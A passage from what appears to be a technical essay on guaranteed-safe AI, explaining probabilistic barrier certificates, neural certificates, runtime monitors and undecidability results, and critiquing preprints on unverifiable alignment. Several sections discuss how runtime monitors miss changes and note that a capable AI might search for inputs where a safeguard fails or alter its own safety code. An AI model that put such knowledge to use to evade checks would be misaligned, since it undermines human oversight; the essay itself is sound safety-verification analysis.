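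*Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) stresses that the function must not be negative. Suppose a robot moves one step towards an edge or one step away with equal probability, and let $V = 1 - d/10$, where $d$ is its distance from the edge in steps. This function is 1 at the edge and its expected value never changes. A robot that starts ten steps away is certain to reach the edge eventually, but $V$ starts at 0, so using it as a certificate would wrongly give a probability of zero. The error arises because $V$ is negative beyond ten steps, and large negative values on the few trajectories that wander far away cancel out the 1s from those that have ended at the edge.

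*On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) shows that a certificate is also an upper bound on the result of each stage of a step-by-step calculation like those in the previous section. An engineer can therefore guess a function and check that it is a certificate instead of calculating the exact answer, though a poor guess gives a loose bound.

### A robot ten steps from an edge

Now suppose the robot starts ten steps from the edge and moves towards it with probability $p$ and away from it otherwise. The engineers know only that $p$ is at most 0.4. It may vary with the floor, the battery or anything that has happened so far. Let

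$$V(d) = \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^d.$$

This is always positive, and it is 1 at the edge. Its expected value after one step is

$$p\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{d-1} + (1-p)\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{d+1} = \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^d\left(\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{5}{6}p\right).$$

The last bracket is at most 1 whenever $p$ is at most 0.4, so $V$ is a certificate. The probability that the robot ever reaches the edge is at most $(2/3)^{10}$, or about 0.017.

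The condition holds at every step for each allowed value of $p$, so the engineers didn't have to choose a value or assume that it stays the same. They also didn't have to divide the platform into a finite number of states. The bound can't be lowered, because a robot with $p = 0.4$ at every step reaches the edge with probability exactly $(2/3)^{10}$. To meet a limit of 0.001, the robot would have to start 18 steps from the edge.

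If $p$ could be as high as 0.42, the bracket could reach 1.017 and $(2/3)^d$ would no longer be a certificate. But $(21/29)^d$ would be, with a bound of 0.040, so the failure of one function doesn't prove that the robot is dangerous. If $p$ could be as high as 0.45, the best bound would be 0.13. At 0.5, no certificate could give a bound below 1, because the robot would be certain to reach the edge.

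Engineers who know that $p$ is constant can use a function that depends on it, and so see which values of $p$ are safe enough. For this robot, $(p/(1-p))^d$ gives a bound of only 0.0002 if $p$ is 0.3. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) applies this idea to a large class of systems by treating the unknown number as a part of the state that never changes. The proof then covers every constant value in a range, but it may fail if the number changes during a run, because the function's value can then jump.

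### Certificates with a time limit

Suppose there is also a one in a million chance at each step that a gust throws the robot over the edge from wherever it is. A gust is certain to come eventually, so there is no useful bound for all time. For cases like this, engineers weaken the condition and let the expected value rise by a small amount $c$ at each step:

$$E[V(s') \mid s] \le V(s) + c.$$

The probability of reaching an unsafe state within $T$ steps is then at most

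$$V(s_0) + cT.$$

The proof applies the earlier argument to $V + c(T - t)$, where $t$ is the number of steps taken. At each step, $V$ rises by at most $c$ on average and $c(T - t)$ falls by $c$, so the sum never rises on average. Its starting value is $V(s_0) + cT$.

A gust can raise $V$ to at most 1, so it adds at most 0.000001 to the expected value at each step, and $c$ can equal that amount. Over 1,000 steps the robot's bound is 0.017 + 0.001 = 0.018. Over a million steps the bound exceeds 1 and is useless, although the chance of at least one gust by then is about 63%.

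Most published certificates for random systems use this weaker condition, according to *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate*. *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions* (2025) gives an example in which $c$ is 17/150. To keep the probability that a quantity $x$ exceeds $\Delta$ within $N$ steps below $\rho$, it is enough to start with

$$x \le \rho\Delta - \frac{17N}{150}.$$

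Each further step that the guarantee covers therefore lowers the highest permitted starting value by 17/150.

Requiring the condition to hold at every step can also be too strict. A walking robot might lean towards the edge on every odd step and recover on the next, so a natural certificate would alternately rise and fall. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) describes certificates that relax this requirement. For the walking robot, an engineer could apply Ville's inequality separately to the odd and even steps and add the two bounds.

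### A theorem that was wrong

Safety with probability one is harder to certify. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) presented a theorem with a condition that was supposed to guarantee it for systems that move continuously under random noise. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) showed that both the theorem and its proof are invalid.

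The condition only limits how fast the system approaches the boundary on average. A particle that noise pushes equally in both directions satisfies it, because its average distance from the boundary doesn't change. But like the robot with $p = 0.5$, the particle is certain to reach the boundary eventually. Another kind of function, which grows without limit near the boundary, does guarantee safety with probability one, as So and colleagues also proved.

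Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of theory from errors of calculation, and this was an error of theory. An engineer who relied on the original theorem could have checked its condition correctly and still had no guarantee. Mallik and Žikelić suggest that anyone who needs a probability of one should use ordinary barrier functions, whose conditions must hold for every possible outcome of the noise, regardless of its probability.

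### Networks that propose certificates

For the robot at the edge, a person can guess the function. For more complicated systems, researchers have usually searched among simple formulas such as low-degree polynomials. *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (2025) is an example of a search by optimisation. A *neural certificate* is a function that a neural network computes, so it can have a much more complicated shape.

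Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train one network to control a system and another to serve as its certificate. The certificate is meant to prove that, with at least a given probability, the system reaches a goal without entering an unsafe region. Its value must fall on average by at least some minimum amount at each step until the system reaches the goal. A verifier then checks the certificate over the whole state space.

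The region contains infinitely many points, so the verifier examines a grid. It also computes a *Lipschitz constant* $K$, which limits how much the certificate's expected next value can change over a given distance. If the cell around a grid point $\tilde{x}$ has size $\tau$, and $V_{\min}$ is a lower limit on $V$ in that cell, the verifier requires

$$E[V(\text{next state from } \tilde{x})] < V_{\min} - \tau K.$$

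The expected next value from anywhere else in the cell is at most $\tau K$ higher, so the certificate falls on average from there too. If a point fails this test, the verifier either tries smaller cells or returns the point to the learner as a counterexample. The learner then adjusts the certificate and the controller, and the process repeats.

Certificates are harder to check when the guaranteed probability is high. Badings and colleagues scale certificates to be at most 1 at the start, so a guarantee of 99.9999% requires a value of at least a million in the unsafe region. Such a steep function has a large Lipschitz constant, so checking it requires a very fine grid. They therefore train the network to compute the certificate's logarithm, which only has to reach about 14. In one of their examples, this allows a grid more than 60 times coarser in each dimension.

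Nobody needs to trust or understand the network that proposes the certificate, because the verifier checks the certificate itself. Omohundro would extend this to powerful AI systems by having them produce a simple controller and a proof that the controller is safe. If a system can't do that, he writes, "it has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting".

### What the experiments certified

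The table shows results from Badings and colleagues and from Mallik and Žikelić, whose tool searches for polynomials. Each neural test had ten runs, with a limit of 30 minutes per run except in the four-dimensional test.

| System | Dimensions | Certified probability | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk with unknown parameters | 1 | 90% | In one of three variants, two solvers both ran out of time before classifying 87.5% of the parameter values |
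| Four control tasks, neural certificates | 2 | 99.9999% | 1 run in 40 |
| Triple integrator, neural certificate | 3 | 99.9999% | None |
| Planar robot, neural certificate | 3 | 99.99% | 1 run in 10, and at least 3 in 10 at 99.9999% |
| Preliminary test, neural certificate | 4 | 99.99% | 5 runs in 10, within 90 minutes |

These probabilities are far higher than those from the interval models in the previous section. Badings and colleagues' earlier baseline could not reliably certify more than 80% on two of the four two-dimensional tasks, and failed completely on another. But they could still certify systems with at most four dimensions, and only half the time. The verifier's grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as the number of cells does. The networks were also tiny, with three hidden layers of 128 neurons each, or about 33,000 parameters.

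Reinforcement learning might also provide certificates. Many learning agents already estimate a *value function*, the total reward they can expect from each state, with later rewards counting for less. If the only reward is for being at the goal, this value tends to rise as the agent gets closer, so a constant minus the value tends to fall. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with suitable rewards, this difference is a valid certificate for any policy that achieves its goal with probability one. The proof requires some further conditions, such as a limit on the average time the policy takes.

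This would replace a difficult search with something learning agents compute anyway. However, Abate and colleagues tested it only on small grid worlds with a finite number of states, where they could calculate the value function exactly. In a large system the agent would have only an estimate of that function, and a small error could make the certificate rise where it should fall, so a verifier would still have to check the certificate everywhere.

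### When the world changes after the proof

A certificate can fail if the model leaves out a disturbance. Omohundro distinguishes random events that an adversary can influence from those they can't. The robot's certificate covers an adversary who picks any probability up to 0.4 at each step, but not one who can tilt the platform and raise the probability to 0.5.

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors meant to detect such changes while the system is running. When a certificate must fall at every step, a single rise proves that something is wrong, much as one reading above 62°C does for the heater. When it only has to fall on average, some rises are normal, so the monitor has to collect more evidence.

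The monitor bets imaginary money. It starts with £1, and before each step it can bet that the certificate will rise by more than the model allows. If the certificate is valid, no betting strategy makes money on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 5%. The monitor raises an alarm at £20, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% however long the system runs, but doesn't guarantee that it will detect a real change in time.

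Suppose the probability that the robot steps towards the edge rises from 0.4 to 0.5. The best possible bet multiplies the monitor's money by 1.25 after a step towards the edge and by 0.83 after a step away. The money then grows by about 2% a step and typically takes around 150 steps to reach £20. By then, a robot that started ten steps from the edge has about a 40% chance of having fallen off.

In Giacobbe and colleagues' tests, the best monitor for a heated building detected an 8% heating loss in all 50 runs, but half of the alarms took more than about 3,000 observations. No monitor raised an alarm in any run on a system of tanks with a fault that violated the certificate in about 5% of observations. Weakening a standard controller by 5% made the certificate's condition fail throughout every run, but each monitor detected this in fewer than half of the runs. Giacobbe and colleagues also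 tested 16 controllers with neural certificates from Badings and colleagues under changed conditions. The best monitor raised an alarm in 43% of runs and the others in about 11%.

An alarm doesn't necessarily mean danger either. In another of their examples, a robot walks towards a target and slips backwards on a quarter of its steps, so it gains an average of half a step each time. If it meets a slope missing from the model, it slips more often and gains less than the certificate requires. But it still makes progress on average as long as it slips on fewer than half of its steps.

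### Wrong readings and undefined harm

The proofs above also assume the state is known. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* expresses its bound in terms of the starting state, and *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) explicitly assumes this state is known in advance. If the robot's sensor shows ten steps when the true distance is eight, the correct bound is 0.039 instead of 0.017. Engineers can allow for sensor error by using the shortest distance consistent with the reading, if they know how large the error can be.

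A wrong reading can do more harm if the controller uses it to choose actions. Suppose the robot moves away from the edge 60% of the time because it steers by a compass. If the compass points the wrong way, the robot moves towards the edge 60% of the time and is certain to fall off eventually. The certificate would have to satisfy its condition for the action each possible reading leads to, and no useful function does so here. Giacobbe and colleagues' monitor would not necessarily help, because it also treats the observed state as the real one.

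Checking that the function is at least 1 in every unsafe state also requires specifying which states are unsafe, and Mallik and Žikelić's algorithm needs them described by polynomial inequalities. This is easy for the edge of a platform, but Omohundro also wants proofs that social mechanisms are not vulnerable to manipulation. A commenter asked him whether philosophers yet understand human values and agency well enough to formalise social systems and the properties they ought to have. The commenter thought they did not, and that philosophy was progressing too slowly to solve the problems in time.

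A certificate that a system stays out of a large set of states also covers every smaller set inside it, so engineers don't always need to describe the unsafe states exactly. If a warehouse robot must not injure anyone, they can treat every state in which it moves within a metre of a person as unsafe, without defining injury. They only need to know that the robot can't injure anyone from further away. Nobody has a comparable boundary for manipulation. A set large enough to include every manipulative conversation might have to include nearly all conversations, and a system that avoided them all would be of little use.

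## Undecidable questions, and when a margin makes them decidable

When a search for a certificate fails, the engineer can't tell whether the system is dangerous or the search was too short. For systems that can run arbitrary computations, no program can always decide correctly, in finite time, whether a given system is safe. How much this matters for AI depends on whether anyone needs a verdict on every system, and whether the verdict has to be exact.

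### Why no checker works on every program

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose somebody claims to have such a checker. We can then write a new program that runs the checker on the new program's own code. The new program loops forever if the verdict is "stops" and stops if the verdict is "runs forever", so the checker is wrong either way. A question is *undecidable* if no procedure gives the right answer in every case.

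Questions about safety have the same problem. For any program P, we can build a robot controller that keeps the robot still while it runs P and drives the robot off its platform if P ever stops. This controller is unsafe exactly when P stops, so a program that could decide whether any given controller is safe could also solve Turing's problem. In 1953 Henry Rice proved a general version, now called *Rice's theorem*, in which any property of what a program computes is undecidable unless every program has it or none does. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as its length.

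Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that is right about every program, but people can still prove properties of individual programs. For example, reading the code of a controller that never moves the robot is enough to show that it is safe. A verifier can also answer "don't know". Compilers for many programming languages similarly reject a program if they can't establish that it handles its data correctly, even though it might have run without trouble. A cautious verifier would reject most controllers that run an arbitrary program P before deciding whether to drive off the platform, but nobody needs such controllers.

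Designers can also restrict themselves to systems that they know how to judge. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (de Melo, 2024) proposes building AI systems from operations already proved safe, with an architecture that guarantees halting. There are infinitely many such systems, even though no procedure can judge every AI system. This approach only works if the operations remain safe when combined. Ten steps towards a cliff edge can be fatal even if one is harmless, so the designer has to prove something stronger about each operation, such as that it preserves an invariant.

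### A particle and a crystal

In 1990 Cristopher Moore showed that a single particle moving through a suitably shaped field of force in three dimensions can simulate any computer. The digits of the particle's position serve as the computer's memory. For example, a coordinate of 0.1101 in binary stores the symbols 1, 1, 0 and 1, and the motion shifts them along by stretching or squeezing the coordinate. Whether the particle ever enters a certain region can then depend on whether a program ever stops. The particle's long-term behaviour is therefore undecidable even if we know its starting point exactly, whereas predictions of ordinary chaos fail because nobody knows the starting point precisely enough.

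Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, found the same difficulty in a question physicists ask about real materials. The *spectral gap* of a material is the difference between its lowest possible energy and the next lowest. The paper describes an imaginary material for each whole number $n$. In each material, particles sit on a square grid and interact only with their nearest neighbours. As the grid grows without limit, the gap stays at or above 1 if a certain program halts on input $n$, and there is no gap if the program runs forever.

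The lowest-energy state of such a material encodes the whole history of a computation, and the interactions add a little energy if the history includes a halt. With only one copy of the computation, this extra energy would shrink toward zero as the grid grew. Cubitt and colleagues therefore use a pattern of tiles that never repeats and contains squares of ever larger sizes, each with its own copy of the computation. If the program halts, every square large enough to hold the complete run adds some energy, and the number of these squares grows with the area of the grid.

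Any finite grid has a finite list of energy levels, and a computer with enough time can calculate them to any accuracy. Only the question about the infinite limit is undecidable. Calculations for small grids may not help with it, because if a program halts after a trillion steps, its halting doesn't affect the energy levels of a grid too small to hold those steps.

This result also shows that a question can be undecidable even when a wide margin separates the possible answers. The gap in the limit is always either at least 1 or absent, but no algorithm can tell which for every material. In addition, for any consistent set of axioms that a program can list, there is a particular material for which the axioms don't determine whether it has a gap.

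### Answers that survive small errors

Moore's particle has to move with perfect precision. If the box is a metre wide, storing 100 binary digits in one coordinate requires an accuracy of about $10^{-30}$ metres, while a proton is about $10^{-15}$ metres across. Do the undecidable questions remain undecidable when the model allows for errors?

A *hybrid system* combines continuous motion with sudden switches, as a heater and its thermostat do. It is undecidable in general whether a hybrid system ever reaches an unsafe state. In 1999 Martin Fränzle gave a procedure that fails only on systems whose safety depends on a complete absence of noise. In 2001 Eugene Asarin and Ahmed Bouajjani proved a similar result for several kinds of model, including Turing machines. They showed that if sufficiently small errors never change which states a system can reach, its reachability is decidable.

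Suppose a trolley starts 1 metre from a line on the floor and halves its distance to the line every second. To check whether the trolley ever enters an unsafe region, a procedure can alternate between two searches. The first follows the exact motion and looks for a moment when the trolley enters the region. The second divides the floor into cells and tries to prove that the trolley stays out of the region even with a small error at every step. Whenever the proof fails, the second search tries again with a smaller error.

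If the trolley can be off by $\varepsilon$ each second, it may end up almost $2\varepsilon$ beyond the line. If the unsafe region starts 10 centimetres beyond the line, the second search proves that the trolley is safe once the allowed error, including the rounding to cells, is below 5 centimetres. But if the unsafe region starts exactly at the line, neither search ever finishes, because the exact trolley never reaches the line but with any error it might. A person can see that the exact trolley is safe, but this procedure can't prove it, and for complicated systems no procedure always can.

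No procedure can always tell in advance whether a system has enough slack. Allowing errors can only add to the states a system might reach, so if allowing them changes the answer, the exact system must have been safe. A test for slack would therefore let us decide every case, by running the two searches on systems with slack and answering "safe" for the rest. No such test can exist, because the original question is undecidable.

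In 2012 Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke avoided this problem by changing the permitted answers. The engineer chooses a tolerance $\delta$, and the solver returns either "safe" or "unsafe under some perturbation of size $\delta$". It always finishes if the variables have bounded ranges and the question covers a bounded time. When both answers are true, the solver may return either. For example, if the unsafe region starts at the line, both answers are correct for the trolley over ten seconds, because errors of 1 millimetre a second could bring it to the line after nine seconds.

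The solver never reports that an unsafe system is safe. It may reject a safe system, but only if a perturbation of size $\delta$ would make it unsafe, and most engineers would want to redesign such a system. The cell models discussed earlier have no such limit on how conservative they are until someone refines the cells. The solver can still be very slow, because its running time may grow exponentially with the number of variables.

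### Memory that noise erases

Random noise can also help with questions about unlimited time. For some simple systems, no program can compute long-run statistics such as the fraction of time the system spends in each part of its state space. In 2012, Mark Braverman, Alexander Grigo and Cristóbal Rojas proved that adding even a little random noise to such a system makes these statistics computable.

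This works because noise erases the effect of the system's starting point. Suppose that at every step there is a 10% chance that noise moves the system to a random point unrelated to its previous position. After 100 steps, the probability that its position still depends on its starting point is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003%. A computer can therefore get accurate long-run statistics by approximately simulating a few hundred steps. A general computation might need a digit stored a million steps earlier, and by then the noise will have destroyed it.

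Real computers do keep data for years despite noise, because they store each digit in many electrons and correct errors. But their memory is finite, so every question about a single isolated computer is decidable in principle. The obstacle in practice is the amount of computation needed to check the answer, since a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory has about $10^{38{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible states.

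A change doesn't have to be random to destroy a computation. Researchers had extended the spectral gap result to particles in a single line, and Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, tested how fragile that version is. In the original construction, special marker particles divide the line into segments, and each segment runs its own copy of the computation. A segment of length $w$ lowers the total energy by at most

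$$2^{-2^w}.$$

If the program halts, the lowest-energy arrangement has many segments, each just long enough to show the halt.

Castilla-Castellano and Lucia add a small energy penalty $\varepsilon$ for every marker. If $\varepsilon$ is one billionth, a segment of five or more particles lowers the energy by at most $2^{-32}$, about 0.2 billionths, which is less than its marker adds. The material then no longer contains many copies of a long computation. A computer can determine whether the altered material has a gap by calculating the lowest energy of every line up to a certain length, which depends on $\varepsilon$ but not on the program. The material has a gap if all of these energies are at least 1, and no gap if any is below zero.

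Not every small change has this effect. The researchers who built the one-dimensional example had argued that it survives small changes to some of its existing interactions, and the new proof covers only one added term. The proof shows that a small change can make an undecidable question decidable, but not that every imperfection in a real material would do so.

### A margin of 98 percentage points that doesn't help

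Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon found a case in 2003 where neither randomness nor tolerance makes the question decidable. They considered an agent that acts in a system with a finite number of states and known probabilities but can't see which state the system is in. If there is no limit on a plan's length, it is undecidable whether some plan reaches a goal with high probability. This remains undecidable even if we know that either some plan succeeds at least 99% of the time or no plan succeeds more than 1% of the time.

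Here the plan stores the computation, so randomness doesn't erase it. The plan can be any length, even if the system has few states. In outline, the proof treats the plan as a written record of a program's run, which the system checks for mistakes using random tests. A plan that passes exists only if the program halts.

An attacker who sends messages to a machine without seeing its internal state is in the agent's position. No procedure can determine, even approximately, for every such machine, whether some sequence of messages will cause harm with probability above 1%. But limiting the length of the sequence makes the question decidable. With ten possible messages and 20 turns, there are $10^{20}$ sequences to check, which is a large but finite number. An approximate answer is also computable if later rewards count for less and less, because distant rewards barely affect the total.

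An engineer can avoid the limit on length by assuming that the attacker can see the state. Extra information never makes an attacker less effective, so the highest probability of harm under this assumption is an upper bound on what the real attacker can achieve. For a finite model, methods like the robust value iteration described earlier can compute this bound. If the bound is below the threshold, the machine passes. If it is above, the machine may still be safe, but the theorem of Madani and colleagues implies that no procedure can always determine whether it is.

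### Tests that skip part of the range

Several preprints from 2025 and 2026 use results like Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can verify the safety of general AI systems. One of them, *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026), argues that a verifier can be any two of sound, complete and tractable, but not all three. A *sound* verifier never certifies a misaligned system, a *complete* one never rejects an aligned system, and a *tractable* one has a running time that grows no faster than some power of the system's size.

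The argument rests partly on Rice's theorem and the difficulty of verifying neural networks exactly. Agarwal acknowledges that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to today's language models, because they have fixed context windows and finite precision. For these models, the argument depends on how difficult checking is in the worst case.

The other part is about evidence. In Agarwal's example, a system outputs 1 for inputs above a threshold $\theta$ and 0 for the rest, and counts as aligned if $\theta$ is at most 0.05. A system with a threshold of 0.04 is therefore aligned and one with a threshold of 0.06 is not, but they behave identically except on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A verifier that never tests an input in that range can't distinguish them, so it must either certify both or reject both.

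This is true when the verifier only runs tests and chooses them without regard to the question. A single test at 0.05 would distinguish the two systems. A verifier that reads the code needs no tests, because it can compare $\theta$ with 0.05 directly. The proof about the water heater covers infinitely many readings in the same way. Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, but Agarwal's proof allows it to use only finitely many outputs.

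Agarwal also reports an experiment with a network of 32 hidden neurons and two inputs. A fast, sound method certified up to 49% of the region where the network was supposed to be safe. This result shows only how loose that one method is. An exact check is still possible, because the network divides its input plane into at most 529 pieces and is linear on each, so a computer could check them all.

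Even if we accept the trilemma, it rules out little that supporters of guaranteed safe AI have asked for. Their framework requires a sound bound, which a verifier can provide even if it rejects some safe systems. Agarwal agrees that verification can be both sound and fast on a bounded set of inputs, and that probabilistic assurance is also possible. The practical question is how many *useful* systems a sound verifier would have to reject, and the trilemma does not include an estimate of that number.

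### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that limiting AI to finite machines, as de Melo suggests, doesn't solve the problem. Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem implies that no procedure can determine, for every specification, whether it holds on all finite machines. But Gumbau Mezquita also points out that checking any one finite machine is decidable. The argument depends on covering all finite machines, which a company that wants to certify one data centre doesn't need to do.

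He answers that a system that rewrites its own code might turn into any of those machines. He proves that, for certain kinds of self-modification, no procedure can determine for every program whether the next version will have the same safety status as the current one. He concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

I don't think this conclusion follows, because it is about systems whose current version we already know to be safe. The question in his theorem is undecidable only because nobody can always tell whether the current version is safe. In his example, a program is "safe" if it finishes on every input, and each modification produces a program that finishes on at most one input. So anyone who knows that the current version is safe also knows that the next one won't be.

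Some systems can also keep changing and stay safe. For example, a thermostat might learn a new heating schedule every week, while one fixed line of its code switches the element off whenever the reading is 60°C or more. Its behaviour may never stop changing, but the proof that the water stays at or below 62°C applies to every version. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted modifications avoids his theorem, though it rules out some self-improvement. The thermostat only has to keep that one line unchanged. If an AI system can access its own hardware, the guarantee also requires evidence that the system can't remove the line.

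A less restrictive rule would let a system adopt any new version if a fixed proof checker accepts a proof that the version is safe. If the original version is safe and the checker is sound, every later version is safe. The system would miss improvements that it can't prove safe. Gumbau Mezquita objects that nothing guarantees the correctness of this repeated certification. But people can verify a small proof checker once, and the rule would forbid the system from changing it.

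This also weakens his argument against using one AI system to supervise another. He thinks an adequate supervisor has to be as capable as the system it supervises, and would need a supervisor of its own. A proof checker doesn't have to be that capable.

He also proves a theorem about weaker verification schemes, which check a finite set of outputs and accept a system if all of them are correct. For every such scheme, he constructs a series of systems that pass at every stage and misbehave on all other inputs. He builds these systems using the list of tests, which is fixed in advance. If testers instead fix the system first, then choose 3,000 inputs at random from those it will receive in use and find no failures, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of one failure in a thousand. His theorem doesn't rule out this bound, which is a weaker claim than that the system never fails.

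### Systems that are allowed to say "don't know"

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. The paper calls a system safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe, and it is an AGI if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

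The proof adapts Turing's. It uses a program that runs the AI system on the program's own code. If the system outputs that the program always stops, the program loops forever. Otherwise, it stops at once. A safe system can't output that the program always stops, because the program would then loop forever. The program therefore stops, and anyone who trusts the system can prove this.

People have the same limitation. If someone asks you whether you will answer "no" to this question, neither "yes" nor "no" is a true answer. A friend who knows that you never lie can still correctly predict that you won't say "no". Panigrahy and Sharan show that, for each safe and trusted system, humans can solve some problems that the system can't. They don't claim that humans are better reasoners overall.

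These problems remain even when the requirements are relaxed. If the question is whether a program stops within $T$ steps, a safe system still has to decline to answer in some cases unless it runs for nearly $T$ steps itself. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider systems that may give probabilities that are wrong by up to 25 percentage points. For any such system that always finishes, there is still a program that provably halts at least 99% of the time and on which the system never gives an answer.

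A cautious system is still safe, because it makes no false claim when it declines to answer. The theorem limits what a safe system can do, but the known examples are programs built around the system's own answers, which a verifier for a car's brakes is unlikely to encounter.

### Where hardness depends on the tolerance

In *The Alignment Trap* (2025), Yao argues that powerful AI systems must have extremely low error rates, and that checking for such low rates is *coNP-complete*. This means that every exact method will take too long on some cases, if a widely held conjecture is right. The proof turns a logical formula with yes-or-no variables into a system that is unsafe on exactly the inputs that make the formula false. Checking that the system is always safe then requires checking that the formula is always true, which is a well-known hard problem.

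A formula that is false in only one case gives an error rate of $2^{-m}$, so the proof works only for tolerances below $2^{-m}$. Yao writes that a tolerance of one in a billion is within the hard range for any sufficiently complex system, but the range shrinks as complexity grows. At $m = 30$, $2^{-m}$ is slightly below one in a billion, so the proof doesn't apply. At $m = 29$ it does, but there are only about 537 million inputs, and a computer running a million tests a second could try them all in nine minutes.

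For larger systems, random testing can be used instead if there is some margin between the true error rate and the limit. Three billion random tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the error rate is at most one in a billion, and at a million tests a second they take 50 minutes. A system whose true error rate is a hundredth of that limit would pass about 97% of the time. It could still be very hard to tell whether an error rate is just above or just below one in a billion.

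Yao has two further arguments that safe systems are vanishingly rare. In the first, Yao counts all the ways a system could respond to its inputs and assumes that only one of them is safe. That wouldn't imply that safe systems are hard to build, since programs that sort a list correctly are also a tiny fraction of all programs, and people write them all the time. In the second, Yao claims that any robustly safe network becomes unsafe after an arbitrarily small change to its parameters. But Yao also states in the proof that the safety margin changes continuously with the parameters, so a network with some margin stays safe under small enough changes.

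Yao's best argument is that a capable AI system may search for the rare inputs on which a safeguard fails, as an attacker would. Random testing is then not enough. The verifier has to rule out every bad input, so the hardness result applies again. But that result is about the hardest systems of each size, and designers can choose systems that are easier to check.

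## Guarantees about the path and guarantees about the limit

Many undecidable questions are about unlimited time, and setting a deadline often makes them decidable. A deadline also changes how useful a guarantee is. The heater example showed that a bound for this year and a claim about the long run don't imply each other. They are easy to confuse, partly because "in the limit" can refer to a limit in time, experience or computation.

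### Time, experience and computation

A system may settle into a pattern over time, as the heater's water does when it drifts around 60°C. A learner's beliefs or behaviour may converge as it gathers experience. For example, the guardrail in Bengio and colleagues' first theorem is sure to give a valid bound after enough observations. An estimate may also approach the right answer as a computer spends longer calculating it, even though the system and the data stay the same.

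These limits can give very different impressions of the same machine. If a computer simulates three-hour shifts of the machine that can be Normal, Degraded or Failed, using the worst allowed rates, the fraction of shifts that end in failure approaches 0.000454 as the number of shifts grows. But if the machine ran forever, it would certainly fail. A program that learned the rates from data on a hundred real machines might get the rates right only after most of the machines had broken down.

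ARIA's programme accepted a guarantee that holds only as computation grows without limit. When Dalrymple revised his thesis for the programme, he widened its aims beyond sound bounds to include estimates with "merely asymptotic correctness guarantees", provided they use adversarial training. On the verifier scale described at the start, this added level 7 to levels 8 and 9. At level 7, an AI system estimates probabilities alongside a search for the worst way to fill in whatever the world model leaves open.

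The highest risk found by an unfinished search of this kind can be far below the true worst case, but never above it. Suppose the model allows a billion patterns of gusts, and only one would crash a drone. If the search tries patterns in random order, it has a 1% chance of missing the fatal one even after covering 99% of them. Trying the patterns that seem most likely to cause a crash first should help, but by an unknown amount.

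Dalrymple still wanted the controllers themselves to have safety guarantees over a finite period. The result could be a claim such as "the probability of harm in the next hour is about 0.0001", where the figure is exact only after unlimited computation. He also considered accepting the record of a randomised calculation as a certificate. A checker would confirm that the steps were valid and that the random numbers came from a trusted public source. If the method is only asymptotically correct, this check proves that the calculation was carried out properly, but not that it ran for long enough to give an accurate answer.

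### How small risks add up

Suppose a system fails with probability $e$ at each step, if it hasn't failed already. It survives $T$ steps with probability $(1-e)^T$, so the probability that it has failed by then is

$$1 - (1-e)^T.$$

For any $e$ above zero, this tends to 1 as $T$ grows. The limit is therefore the same for very safe and very dangerous systems, which can be told apart only over a finite period.

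| Chance of failure per hour | Within 1 year | Within 100 years | Within 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.9% | 58% | Almost 100% |
| One in a billion | 0.0009% | 0.09% | 8% |

Even if the risk at each step falls towards zero, the system may still be certain to fail. Suppose a heater that has lasted until year $n$ boils in that year with probability $1/(n+1)$. The probability that it survives $T$ years is

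$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{3}{4} \times \dots \times \frac{T}{T+1} = \frac{1}{T+1},$$

which tends to zero. The heater becomes safer every year and still boils eventually. But if the risk is 0.001 in the first year and halves every year after that, the total can never exceed 0.002. A bound for all time needs the yearly risks to add up to a small number, so they have to shrink fast enough. The robot that tends to walk away from its edge meets this condition, which is why its certificate could give a bound of 0.017 for all time.

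### A machine that is certain to fail

The three-state machine does not meet it. A Normal machine becomes Degraded with probability at least 0.01 an hour, and a Degraded one fails with probability at least 0.001 an hour. So whatever rates the opponent picks, a working machine fails within two hours with probability at least 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001. It survives $k$ two-hour periods with probability at most $0.99999^k$, which tends to zero as $k$ grows. Under every allowed model, therefore, the machine eventually fails with probability 1.

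The models disagree widely about when. Suppose the rates are constant, with $a$ for degrading, $r$ for repair and $f$ for failing when Degraded. The machine spends an average of $1/f$ hours in the Degraded state before it fails, because each of those hours has a probability $f$ of being the last. It gets repaired with probability $r$ in each of them, so it has $r/f$ repairs on average. It is Normal once at the start and once after every repair, for an average of $1/a$ hours each time. The mean time to failure is therefore

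$$\left(\frac{r}{f} + 1\right)\frac{1}{a} + \frac{1}{f}.$$

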